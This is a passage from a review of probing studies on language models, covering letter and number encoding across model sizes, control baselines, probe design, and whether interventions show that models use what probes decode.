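The researchers drew 800 examples for each of eleven tasks from a list of 6,000 common English words. In some tasks the answer is the first, last or most frequent letter, and in others it is a count. The model reads each word in a sentence it has to complete, such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is', and in a neutral sentence, 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' A logistic regression then predicts the letter from a single vector. No word appears in both its training and test examples.

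In the neutral sentence, the probe reads either the vector of the word's last token or the average of its tokens' vectors. These vectors depend only on the word and the few characters before it, so they show what the model stores with the word when no question has been asked. In the question, the probe reads the last token, where the model would begin its answer.

Probes recovered the first, last and most frequent letter from the word's own tokens in all 16 models, but not reliably better in larger ones. The correlation between probe accuracy and the logarithm of parameter count was 0.47 for the last letter (p = 0.066), −0.05 for the most frequent letter and −0.16 for the first. Much of this information comes straight from the embedding table. For the last letter, the embedding vectors alone gave the probe 73% of its advantage over the crude clues.

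At the answer position, the correlation with model size was 0.73 for the last letter (p = 0.002) and 0.72 for the most frequent letter. Probes for the first letter already averaged 99.4%, which left little room for improvement with size.

These p-values alone don't show that the two signals differ. With 16 models, a correlation of 0.50 would have been significant, and the stored signal for the last letter fell just short of that. A more direct test subtracts each model's score at the word from its score at the answer position. This difference grew by 9.1 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters for the last letter (p = 0.017) and by 12.9 points for the most frequent letter (p = 0.011). In Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy for the last letter was 5 points lower at the answer position than at the word's own tokens. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it was 9 points higher.

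Processing can't add information about the word's spelling, so the larger models' gain must come from making that information easier to extract. They may combine information from several tokens, compute the answer, or convert stored information into a form that suits a linear probe. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The researchers also compared the last token of the question with the last token of the neutral sentence. The table shows how much this difference grows, in percentage points, with each tenfold increase in parameters, for prompts without worked examples. "Early" means the first quarter of the layers and "late" means the second half.

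| Property | All layers | Within families | Late layers | Early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | 12.6 | 12.5 | 16.2 | −1.4 |
| Most frequent letter | 19.2 | 17.3 | 20.2 | −0.3 |
| Letter at a given position | 14.0 | 16.0 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Letter before a given letter | 9.4 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 0.4 |

The slopes within families are about as steep as the pooled ones. Based on the listed sizes, about 80% of the variation in log size is within families, and Qwen3 and OLMo 2 each account for roughly a third of that within-family variation. Differences between families therefore can't explain most of the trend, and no single family dominates it as Pythia does in Li and Kim's survey.

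The early layers provide a check on width. A model's layers all have the same width, so if giving the probes more inputs had raised the larger models' scores, it should have raised them in the early layers too. On the question prompt, the early-layer probes' accuracy for the last letter averaged 75%, but it changed by only −0.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters, even though width within Qwen3 alone rises from 1,024 to 4,096. Each probe had only about 530 training examples, fewer than the number of dimensions in any of the models, so a strong effect of width was quite possible.

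These results don't fit the simplest version of the width artefact, in which more inputs mean a higher score everywhere. But width could still explain them if late layers spread a property over more dimensions than early ones do, because averaging over those dimensions would then help the wider models only in the late layers.

The signal at the answer position also depends on the question in the prompt. In another test, the probe still predicted the last letter, but the prompt contained a different question about the word, such as how many letters it has. The right question raised accuracy by 24.1 points over the neutral sentence. About 22% of that gain also appeared with a prompt that led up to an unspecified answer, a wrong question added another 8%, and the remaining 70% required the right question. For the most frequent letter, the right question accounted for only 40% of the gain, so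 a good part of the gain there comes from having any question about letters in the prompt.

### What each control changed

As the study's most important control, the researchers trained predictors on crude clues alone. These clues are a word's length, the set of letters in it (without their order) and, if the task asks about a particular letter, that letter. The best predictor's accuracy is the word-only floor. For the last letter, the floor is about 55%, far above the 14.5% from always guessing the most common answer. The set of letters is a strong clue, since a word that contains "g", "i" and "n" quite often ends in "g".

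The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. When the prompt began with three worked examples, the probe identified the last letter with 94.5% accuracy after the question and 54.8% after the neutral sentence. Half of the signal seems to remain without the question when measured from the 14.5% baseline, but none remains when measured from the 55.2% floor.

The floor is the same for every model, so subtracting it can't change a slope across models. But the floor still limits how a slope can be interpreted, because if larger models only made a word's length and set of letters easier to read, their scores would rise towards the floor and then stop. For the last letter, all 16 models scored above the floor once the question was asked.

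The counting tasks failed this test at first. One task was to count how often a given letter occurs in a word, and the researchers had balanced the examples by count. A letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so length alone predicted the count with 43.9% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for always guessing the most common answer. All the clues combined predicted it with 67.6% accuracy, and only 2 of the 16 models beat that floor. The other task was to count the different letters in a word, and 3 models beat that task's floor.

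Giving every count the same mix of word lengths lowered the first task's floor only to 61.1%, because other shortcuts remained. About half of the questions with the answer "three" were about the letter "e", and a word without repeated letters can only have a count of one. The final version uses only words with exactly two repeated letters and balances the letters being counted. Its floor is 40.4%. With three worked examples in the prompt, 14 of the 16 models scored above that floor, by up to 25.9 points.

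In this version, the gain from asking the question did not grow significantly with size (p = 0.24 without worked examples and 0.13 with three). So the size effect for letters doesn't clearly extend to counting. A survey that used the original counting task could easily have found a size trend that reflected how well each model encodes word length.

Picking the best layer inflated scores only slightly, by at most 1.9 points on any task. The researchers had decided in advance to restate their earlier findings if the inflation exceeded 3 points and was larger in deeper models.

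Measuring accuracy on the logit scale removed one apparent effect of model size. With three worked examples, the last-letter probe was 42.4 points more accurate than the model's own answers in the three smallest models, but only 1.3 points more accurate in the three largest. The correlation of this gap with size was −0.81. But the probe scored 99% to 100% on the largest models, so the gap had to shrink as the models' answers improved. On the logit scale, which stretches differences near 100%, the correlation was only −0.31 (p = 0.24). The researchers dropped the claim because they had decided in advance to require a correlation with a magnitude of at least 0.4.

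Two early mistakes in the project show how easily a set-up can create differences between models. In the first, the data contained only about 100 different words. A probe on Qwen3-8B found the most frequent letter with 100% accuracy when the same words appeared in training and testing, but with 35.8% accuracy when they did not. With the list of 6,000 words and separate test words, it scored 84.5%. In the second, the software read the wrong token in Gemma 2, so Gemma-2-9B appeared to name the first letter correctly only 9.8% of the time, although its freely written answers were all correct. An error like this lowers every score in one family, which looks like a real difference between families.

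The paper reports several limits to its evidence. Its 16 models are related, and parameter count remains confounded with family and training choices. Only the Qwen3 and Phi-4 models had further training after pretraining. Each result comes from a single sample of words, and in a check on five models, individual scores varied across samples with a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points. There was no control with random labels. The test words were new to the probe, but it may have already seen some of their tokens. A probe that has learned to match the token "ing" with the label "g" will correctly label a new word ending in that token, which may inflate the stored signal for the last letter.

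Despite these limits, the study shows that a size effect can remain when researchers apply a floor, choose layers fairly and compare models within the same family. Even then, the effect can be limited to certain properties and to the later layers.

### Number probes at equal model size

Research on numbers has more often compared models of similar size. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained probes to recover a number from its vector, to add two numbers and to find the largest of five. ELMo, which builds its vectors from individual characters, did best among the pretrained models. BERT is similar in size but uses pieces of words. With numbers up to 9,999, it found the largest of five only 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the word pieces caused this, because a tokenizer can split two similar numbers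 in very different ways.

One of their baselines, a character network with random weights, was surprisingly competitive, so part of ELMo's lead may come from its design rather than its training. In another, they gave the probe the number itself instead of a vector, and the probe still failed when the range of numbers was large. A low score can therefore result from the probe's limits even if the representation is perfect.

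Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, held model size nearly constant. They tested seven models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" and trained a linear classifier to read the answer from the model's vector at the end of the question. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of the models' written answers. Guessing would score 50%.

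| Model | Probe (%) | Written answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 |

Across all seven models, the two columns correlate at only about 0.45. But Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, apparently imitating the one worked example in the prompt, so their written answers are poor evidence of how they encode numbers. The other five models rank in the same order in both columns.

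Probes on the first three layers were much less accurate, but they predicted the written answers better. Yuchi and colleagues report a strong correlation across all seven models, both for probes that compare the two numbers and those that estimate a number's size. They suggest that information available early is more useful because later layers can still work with it. The strength of this correlation is uncertain because there are only seven models, and two of them derive from the same Llama model.

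Still, neither parameter count nor width can explain these differences. Six of the models have a width of 4,096. The seventh has a width of 3,584 and gives the second-best written answers. Models of equal size evidently differ in how early and how clearly they encode magnitude.

Further training can also change the result without changing a model's size. Ordinary fine-tuning on the comparison task raised the average accuracy of the written answers from 57.3% to 91.6%. When Yuchi and colleagues also rewarded the models for making the comparison easy for a probe to read, the average rose to 94.8%, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse.

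Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, also controlled the training. They trained several architectures, all with a width of 1,024, from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens, then probed the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 for the last digit. The table gives kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect accuracy. Muon and AdamW are two methods of adjusting the weights during training.

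| Model | Parameters | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained with Muon | 320M | 0.85 |
| Transformer, trained with AdamW | 320M | 0.72 |
| Transformer (Muon), numbers moved to unrelated texts | 320M | 0.29 |
| LSTM | 232M | about 0 |
| LSTM with shortcut connections | 232M | 0.39 |

The shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, were enough to raise kappa to 0.39 without extra weights, so the LSTM's smaller size isn't why it failed. The three transformers have the same size and width, but their scores vary by 0.56 depending on the training method and the text around the numbers.

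Fu and colleagues also probed released models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters and found almost none of this variation. The last digit was almost perfectly readable across the whole range, and because of this ceiling effect it can't show whether larger released models encode numbers better.

### Probes that match the shape of the encoding

For numbers, the form of the probe can matter more than the choice of model. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B additions such as "327+471=" and probed the vector of the equals sign for the first digit of the answer. They used four kinds of probe on the same vectors:

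- A linear regression predicts the digit as a single number, w·h + b, and rounds it. It did poorly at every layer.
- A circular probe projects the vector onto a plane and converts the angle of the resulting point into a digit. It reached about 92% in the last layers.
- A logistic regression computes a separate score for each of the ten digits and picks the highest. It did about as well as the circular probe.
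- A small neural network with 512 hidden units did no better than these two.

This seems to be because the model arranges the digits in a circle. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found such circles, one for each digit of a number, and tested them by changing the models' activations. On a circle, 9 lies next to 0, and no straight line through the circle puts the digits in order. If ten equally common digits are evenly spaced on the circle, the best linear regression predicts 1.9 for both 1 and 3, and 7.1 for both 6 and 8. It explains 63% of the variance but gets hardly any digits right after rounding. Logistic regression avoids this problem because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the other nine.

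Linear regression and logistic regression are both "linear", so a study that reports only "a linear probe" omits a choice that can change how models compare. Suppose a small model encodes digits along a line and a large one encodes them just as precisely in a circle. A linear regression would give the small model a higher score, while a logistic regression would score the two equally. The same could have happened when Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan probed Qwen3 models for learners' proficiency, where the probes that predict a number and those that predict a class disagreed about which size was best.

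Probes designed to detect a wave-like pattern also work well on whole numbers. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, used them to identify numbers between 0 and 999 in ordinary sentences, and tested them on numbers that were not in the training set. Across six models of different sizes from three families, accuracy was above 90% in most cases. Most scores below 80% came from the first or last layer, where the information is spread over many more features. This is another reason not to compare models only at the final layer.

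### Several sizes from one family

A probe that fits most members of a family may fail on one. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tried four probes on number embeddings from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 series. The wave-based probe was the best and was nearly perfect on most models. The clear exception was OLMo 2 32B, the largest in its family, whose embeddings hardly show the wave pattern.

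OLMo 2 32B was the most accurate of the four sizes at addition, with an error rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.2% for the 13B model, 1.1% for 7B and 22.2% for 1B. Someone who compared them with the wave-based probe alone would conclude that the 32B model encodes numbers worst. That model may arrange numbers differently in the embedding table, which is all the probe read, or put them into a more useful form in later layers.

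Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, compared two sizes of Llama 2 on addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They used a linear regression to predict the logarithm of each number. The 13-billion model did no better than the 7-billion one on any of their measures, while Mistral-7B scored higher than both. Mistral-7B has the same width as the smaller Llama 2 model, so its higher scores can't be due to the regression having more inputs.

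The tie between the two Llama 2 models is weaker evidence, because the larger model's greater width may have made its probe less accurate. The probes were trained on 7,200 problems with a very weak penalty. The formula for regression without a penalty gives a variance factor of 1.3 at the smaller model's width of 4,096 and 2.5 at the larger model's width of 5,120. The extra noise could have hidden a small real advantage for the larger model.

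A word-only floor would also have been useful here. For numbers of 2 to 10 digits, length alone explains about 99% of the variance in the logarithm, so a probe that only counts digits can reach a very high R² (the share of variance explained). The first layer of the 7-billion model seemed to encode little beyond length, since the predictions for numbers of equal length were nearly the same. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the real one, and these probes did consistently worse. Their stricter measure, the share of predictions within 1% of the true value, stayed below 50% at every layer.

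A probe that appears to measure magnitude may partly be matching digits, which is another shortcut besides length. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models how similar pairs of numbers are. Closeness in value explained about 61% of the variance in the answers, and the number of digits one would have to change explained 21% when used alone. A model can thus rate 331 as close to 231 because they share two digits. The researchers probed the internal vectors of only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and could read both kinds of distance from them.

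Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) cover more sizes within a family in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* They examined 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, including six sizes of Qwen3. In every model they found single neurons whose activity follows a number's size, with a correlation of at least 0.68 on new numbers. They then tested whether neurons that respond most to a certain range of numbers do so for both digits ("17") and words ("seventeen"). The table gives the correlation between the two response patterns, where 1 would mean the notation makes no difference.

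| Family | Parameters | Correlation between digits and words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 0.55, 0.45, 0.46, 0.38, 0.01, 0.36 |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B | 0.64, 0.64, 0.65, 0.69 |

Every Llama model scores higher than every Qwen3 model, including Qwen3 models many times its size. The correlation tends to fall with model size within Qwen3 and rises slightly within Llama. These measurements are of single neurons, so they don't show what a probe on the whole vector could decode.

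Wu and colleagues used such a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of cities from their names. Averaged over the two coordinates, R² was 0.60 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.48 for the largest. Across the six models, R² had a correlation of about −0.78 with log model size, just short of significance. With vectors of up to 5,120 numbers, 45 cities are too few to show that larger models encode geography less clearly, but there is no sign that they encode it more clearly either.

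## Whether larger models use what a probe can read

In Yuchi and colleagues' experiment on comparing numbers, a probe recovered the right answer from every model's vector far more often than the model gave it. A model can therefore carry information that doesn't reach its output. If larger models carry more of this unused information, probe scores will rise with size even where behaviour doesn't improve.

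### Information a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then probed the encoders for tense, using new sentences in both past and present. For an encoder that averages the hidden vectors of a bidirectional LSTM, the probe scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the encoder had trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. The scores also differed by less than a percentage point in the equivalent tests of whether the subject or the object was singular or plural.

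Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two tense scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which are still nearly equal and above the 50% from guessing.

Another of their experiments varied the size of the representation, using LSTMs with 10 to 600 hidden units. The task was to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b start with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. Task accuracy stayed about the same at every size, but a probe for the presence of "c" did worse on the smaller networks. Their explanation is that a small network may keep what the task needs at the expense of everything else.

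If the same is true of language models, spare capacity alone can make a larger model seem to encode more. Two models could produce subject-verb agreement equally well, but the larger one would get a higher probe score on some other property that the smaller one lacked the capacity to retain.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate capacity, though, because the probe on the largest network also got 60 times as many inputs as the probe on the smallest. The researchers varied the size of the probe's hidden layer and found that bigger probes weren't necessarily more accurate, but this didn't change the number of inputs. Untrained networks of each size would have been a useful comparison. It is also hard to find a property that is irrelevant to a language model, since tense, number and even spelling help to predict the next word in some texts. For these models it makes more sense to ask whether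 a particular behaviour depends on the property.

### Parse trees and grammatical choices

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with better syntax probes also make better grammatical choices. It covered 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters: 21 decoders, seven encoders and four encoder-decoders.

The researchers trained their probes to recover a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", it links "prints" to "aggravate". One probe projects the word vectors into 256 dimensions, so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the tree. The researchers then connect all the words using the links with the shortest total distance, and count how many of those links are correct. A variant keeps the model's full width, and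 another kind of probe directly predicts which word each word depends on. They trained all the probes on 39,831 parsed sentences.

For behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues used BLiMP's minimal pairs of sentences, which differ in one grammatical point. A model is right if it gives "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" a higher probability than the same sentence with "aggravates". They then fitted

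behaviour = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

with one observation per model. They also trained a control probe that has nothing to do with syntax. It predicts how similar two words are in meaning, regardless of context, and the researchers trained it at the layers where the syntax probes had done best.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Variance explained (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distances, 256 dimensions | 0.133 | 0.117 | 4.9% |
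| Tree distances, full width | 0.127 | 0.157 | 3.5% |
| Which word each word depends on | 0.000 | 0.998 | none |
| Control, at the layers of the 256-dimension probe | 0.127 | 0.165 | 3.2% |
| Control, at the layers of the dependency probe | 0.043 | 0.031 | 11.7% |

No syntax probe significantly predicted overall behaviour; only a control probe did. This does not rule out a relation between syntax probe scores and behaviour. The first slope has a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.30, so a model with a tree score 10 points higher might score 3 points higher on minimal pairs, or no higher.

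They also fitted the 13 types of grammatical pattern in BLiMP separately. Only two types gave significant results. Both tree-distance probes predicted how well models handle words like "themselves", and the control probe predicted how well they handle irregular word forms. Because the control probe also produced a significant result, the researchers are wary of reading much into one isolated correlation.

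Comparisons within each model gave similar results. For four difficult sets of minimal pairs, they compared whether the probe found the one link that should decide the pair with whether the model preferred the right sentence. On three of the sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40 to 60% of cases for most models, which is about what two unrelated results would give. For example, if the probe found the link in 70% of sentences and the model preferred the right sentence in 60%, the two would match 54% of the time by chance.

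None of these regressions controls for model size. The control probe is meant to capture the general quality of a model's vectors, which may rise with size but isn't the same as size. This omission probably doesn't explain why the correlation is so weak. If tree scores and grammatical choices both improved with size, they would correlate across models even if neither depended on the other, so leaving size out should normally strengthen the correlation.

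The mix of architectures is more likely to have hidden a real relation. The researchers had to score encoders differently from decoders, by masking words one at a time. Three of the encoders are ELECTRA models, which were trained to spot replaced words instead of predicting missing ones, so word probabilities may be a poor test of their grammar. A regression within model families would avoid much of this scatter.

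### Where probes and behaviour agree

The match is closer in other settings. Li and Kim's probes for grammaticality beat chance in models that also preferred the grammatical sentence, although the two measures differed most in small models. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, probes that read a model's vector just before it writes out its reasoning predict its final answer with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) above 0.9 on most tasks. Moving the vector along the probe's direction flips more than half of the answers.

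*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports a similar result for comparing numbers. The model encodes the size of each number along a single direction, with a different direction for each position in the prompt. Some neurons then combine these into another direction that holds the answer, and changing the vector along that direction changes the output. The model computes the position of the larger number. When the researchers copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3.

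The result differs from the parse-tree study's partly because the probed property is closer to the behaviour. A probe for the final answer predicts the behaviour itself, while a tree score averages over every link in a sentence, and most of those links have nothing to do with the error in a minimal pair. Ceiling effects can also hide a relation between probe scores and behaviour.

A mismatch can also look larger than it is if a study counts only the model's top answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave six models short Python programs and asked for the value of a variable. When a model was wrong, a probe recovered the right value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the chance rate. But in 29 to 41% of cases the recovered value was the model's second choice, and the probe never did better than the model's full set of output scores.

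The type of probe matters too, because the best direction for reading a property may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one number in the vector is x₁ = property + noise, another is x₂ = 0.1 × noise, and the model's later layers use only x₁. The ideal probe computes x₁ − 10x₂, which cancels the noise and leaves only the property. But nearly all of this direction's length lies along x₂, so an edit along it changes x₁ by only about a tenth of the edit's size. An edit along the difference between the class averages would change x₁ by the edit's full size, because the averages differ only in x₁. This may be why Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean directions influenced output more than logistic regression directions did.

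*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that unpenalised probes tend to find directions that have no effect on the model's answers when edited. One of its tests uses the birth years of famous people in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had already found a direction that changes the answers. If an edit along a probe's direction has no effect there, it is because the probe missed an effective direction, not because the model lacks one.

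### Removing what the probe found

Interventions test for use more directly. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed one, amnesic probing, in 2021. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises it, they used a linear probe to find where a representation encodes a property, removed those directions and measured how much the model's performance changed. If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, removing it from a vector h gives

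h′ = h − (ŵ·h) ŵ

If a new probe can still detect the property in h′, the researcher repeats the step with the new probe's direction. Removing any part of a vector can impair the model, so a fair test also removes an equal number of random directions as a separate comparison.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows why this control matters. The study split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into many features and deleted equally large groups of them. Deleting features that both the probe and the model use flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe uses and 1% for random features. Much of what the probe had learned therefore had little effect on the model's outputs, though more than random features did.

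An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* studied how Llama-3.2-3B represents a task demonstrated by worked examples. Probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, yet replacing the vector at one of the probed positions did not transfer the task to another prompt at any of the 28 layers. The study concludes that the model spreads the task over many positions. If larger models keep more copies of a property, single edits will make them appear to use it less.

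The layer with the best probe score may also be the wrong place to intervene. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), edits along the direction for a number's size at layer 5, where the encoding was only modest, shifted the model's answer probability by 2.8 percentage points, four times as much as control edits did. In late layers, magnitude seemed to play no part in the comparison, but the paper notes that an edit along one direction could miss a more complicated use. Li and Subramani found that steering worked less well in models that compress their middle layers into few dimensions, even though probes there stayed accurate. The degree of compression may depend on a model's size or family, so the choice of layer matters here too.

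### Comparing interventions across sizes

Few studies run the same intervention on models of several sizes from one family. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, did so with six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. For each model and each of four types of task, Xun trained a logistic regression probe to read a target variable from the vector. Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the vector and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the correct answer over the strongest competing answer, compared with adding random directions of the same length.

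The probes were almost perfect at every model size from the first checkpoint, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The edits had a significant effect in only five of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, and about two would be expected by chance. In four of these five, all within the first 2,000 training steps, the edits pushed the model away from the correct answer. By the end of training, the edits had no significant effect at any model size.

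This is good evidence that a highly accurate probe can find a direction with little influence on the output, in large models as well as small ones. But because probe accuracy was at its ceiling everywhere, the study can't show whether models that gain in probe accuracy also make more use of what the probe reads. The probes were also nearly perfect after less than 1% of training, when the larger models' answers were still close to chance, so the probes may have relied on a surface feature of the prompts.

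Xun further argues that the models use the variable less and less as they encode it more strongly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the vector's component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, while the effect of the edit, divided by this component, stayed below about 0.11%. This ratio is misleading because the edit always has length 1, which is 26 times the typical component at the start of training and less than half of it at the end.

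Suppose the output moves by 0.002 per unit of the edit at both times. The variable's natural influence, the movement per unit times the typical component, then rises by a factor of 57. The ratio falls by the same factor, which makes it look as if the model uses the variable less.

Comparing each edit with random ones of equal length avoids this problem but brings back the effect of width. For small edits, the effect depends on the cosine of the angle between the edit and the direction to which the output is most sensitive. A random direction in a wide space is nearly at right angles to any given one, with a typical cosine of 1/√width. The effect of the probe's direction, in units of the typical random effect, is therefore about

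z = cosine × √width

A cosine of 0.05 gives a z of 1.4 in Pythia-160M (width 768) and 3.6 in Pythia-12B (width 5,120). With a threshold of 2, only the larger model would seem to use the property, although the alignment is the same. Measurement noise can have the opposite effect. In Xun's study, the typical effect of a random edit rose from 0.004 in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest, so a small real effect would be easier to miss at 12 billion parameters.

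A fairer comparison would disturb each model by an amount that is natural for it. A researcher can take two prompts, A and B, that differ only in the property, such as a singular and a plural subject, and give A's vector the component that B's vector has along the probe's direction:

h′ = h_A + (ŵ·h_B − ŵ·h_A) ŵ

The result can then be scored as

share of the effect = (output after the edit − output for A) / (output for B − output for A)

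where "output" is the model's preference for one answer over the other. A score of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means it had the same effect as changing the prompt. Since each model supplies its own scale for both the edit and the output, a wide model with large activations no longer gets a relatively weaker push. Counting flipped answers would not achieve this. An edit that shifts the preference by 1 flips a small model that leads by 0.5 but not a large one that leads by 3.

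Merullo and colleagues came closer to this design when they edited facts, because they calculated each edit from the model's own vectors. The edits worked reliably for common facts in both OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, so linear structure can steer the output at both sizes, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The share also depends on the layer and on how many positions are edited, so researchers need to test both at every model size. The share becomes unstable when a model's output hardly differs between A and B, because the denominator is then close to zero. Researchers therefore have to leave out models too small to do the task, which narrows the range of sizes they can compare for use.
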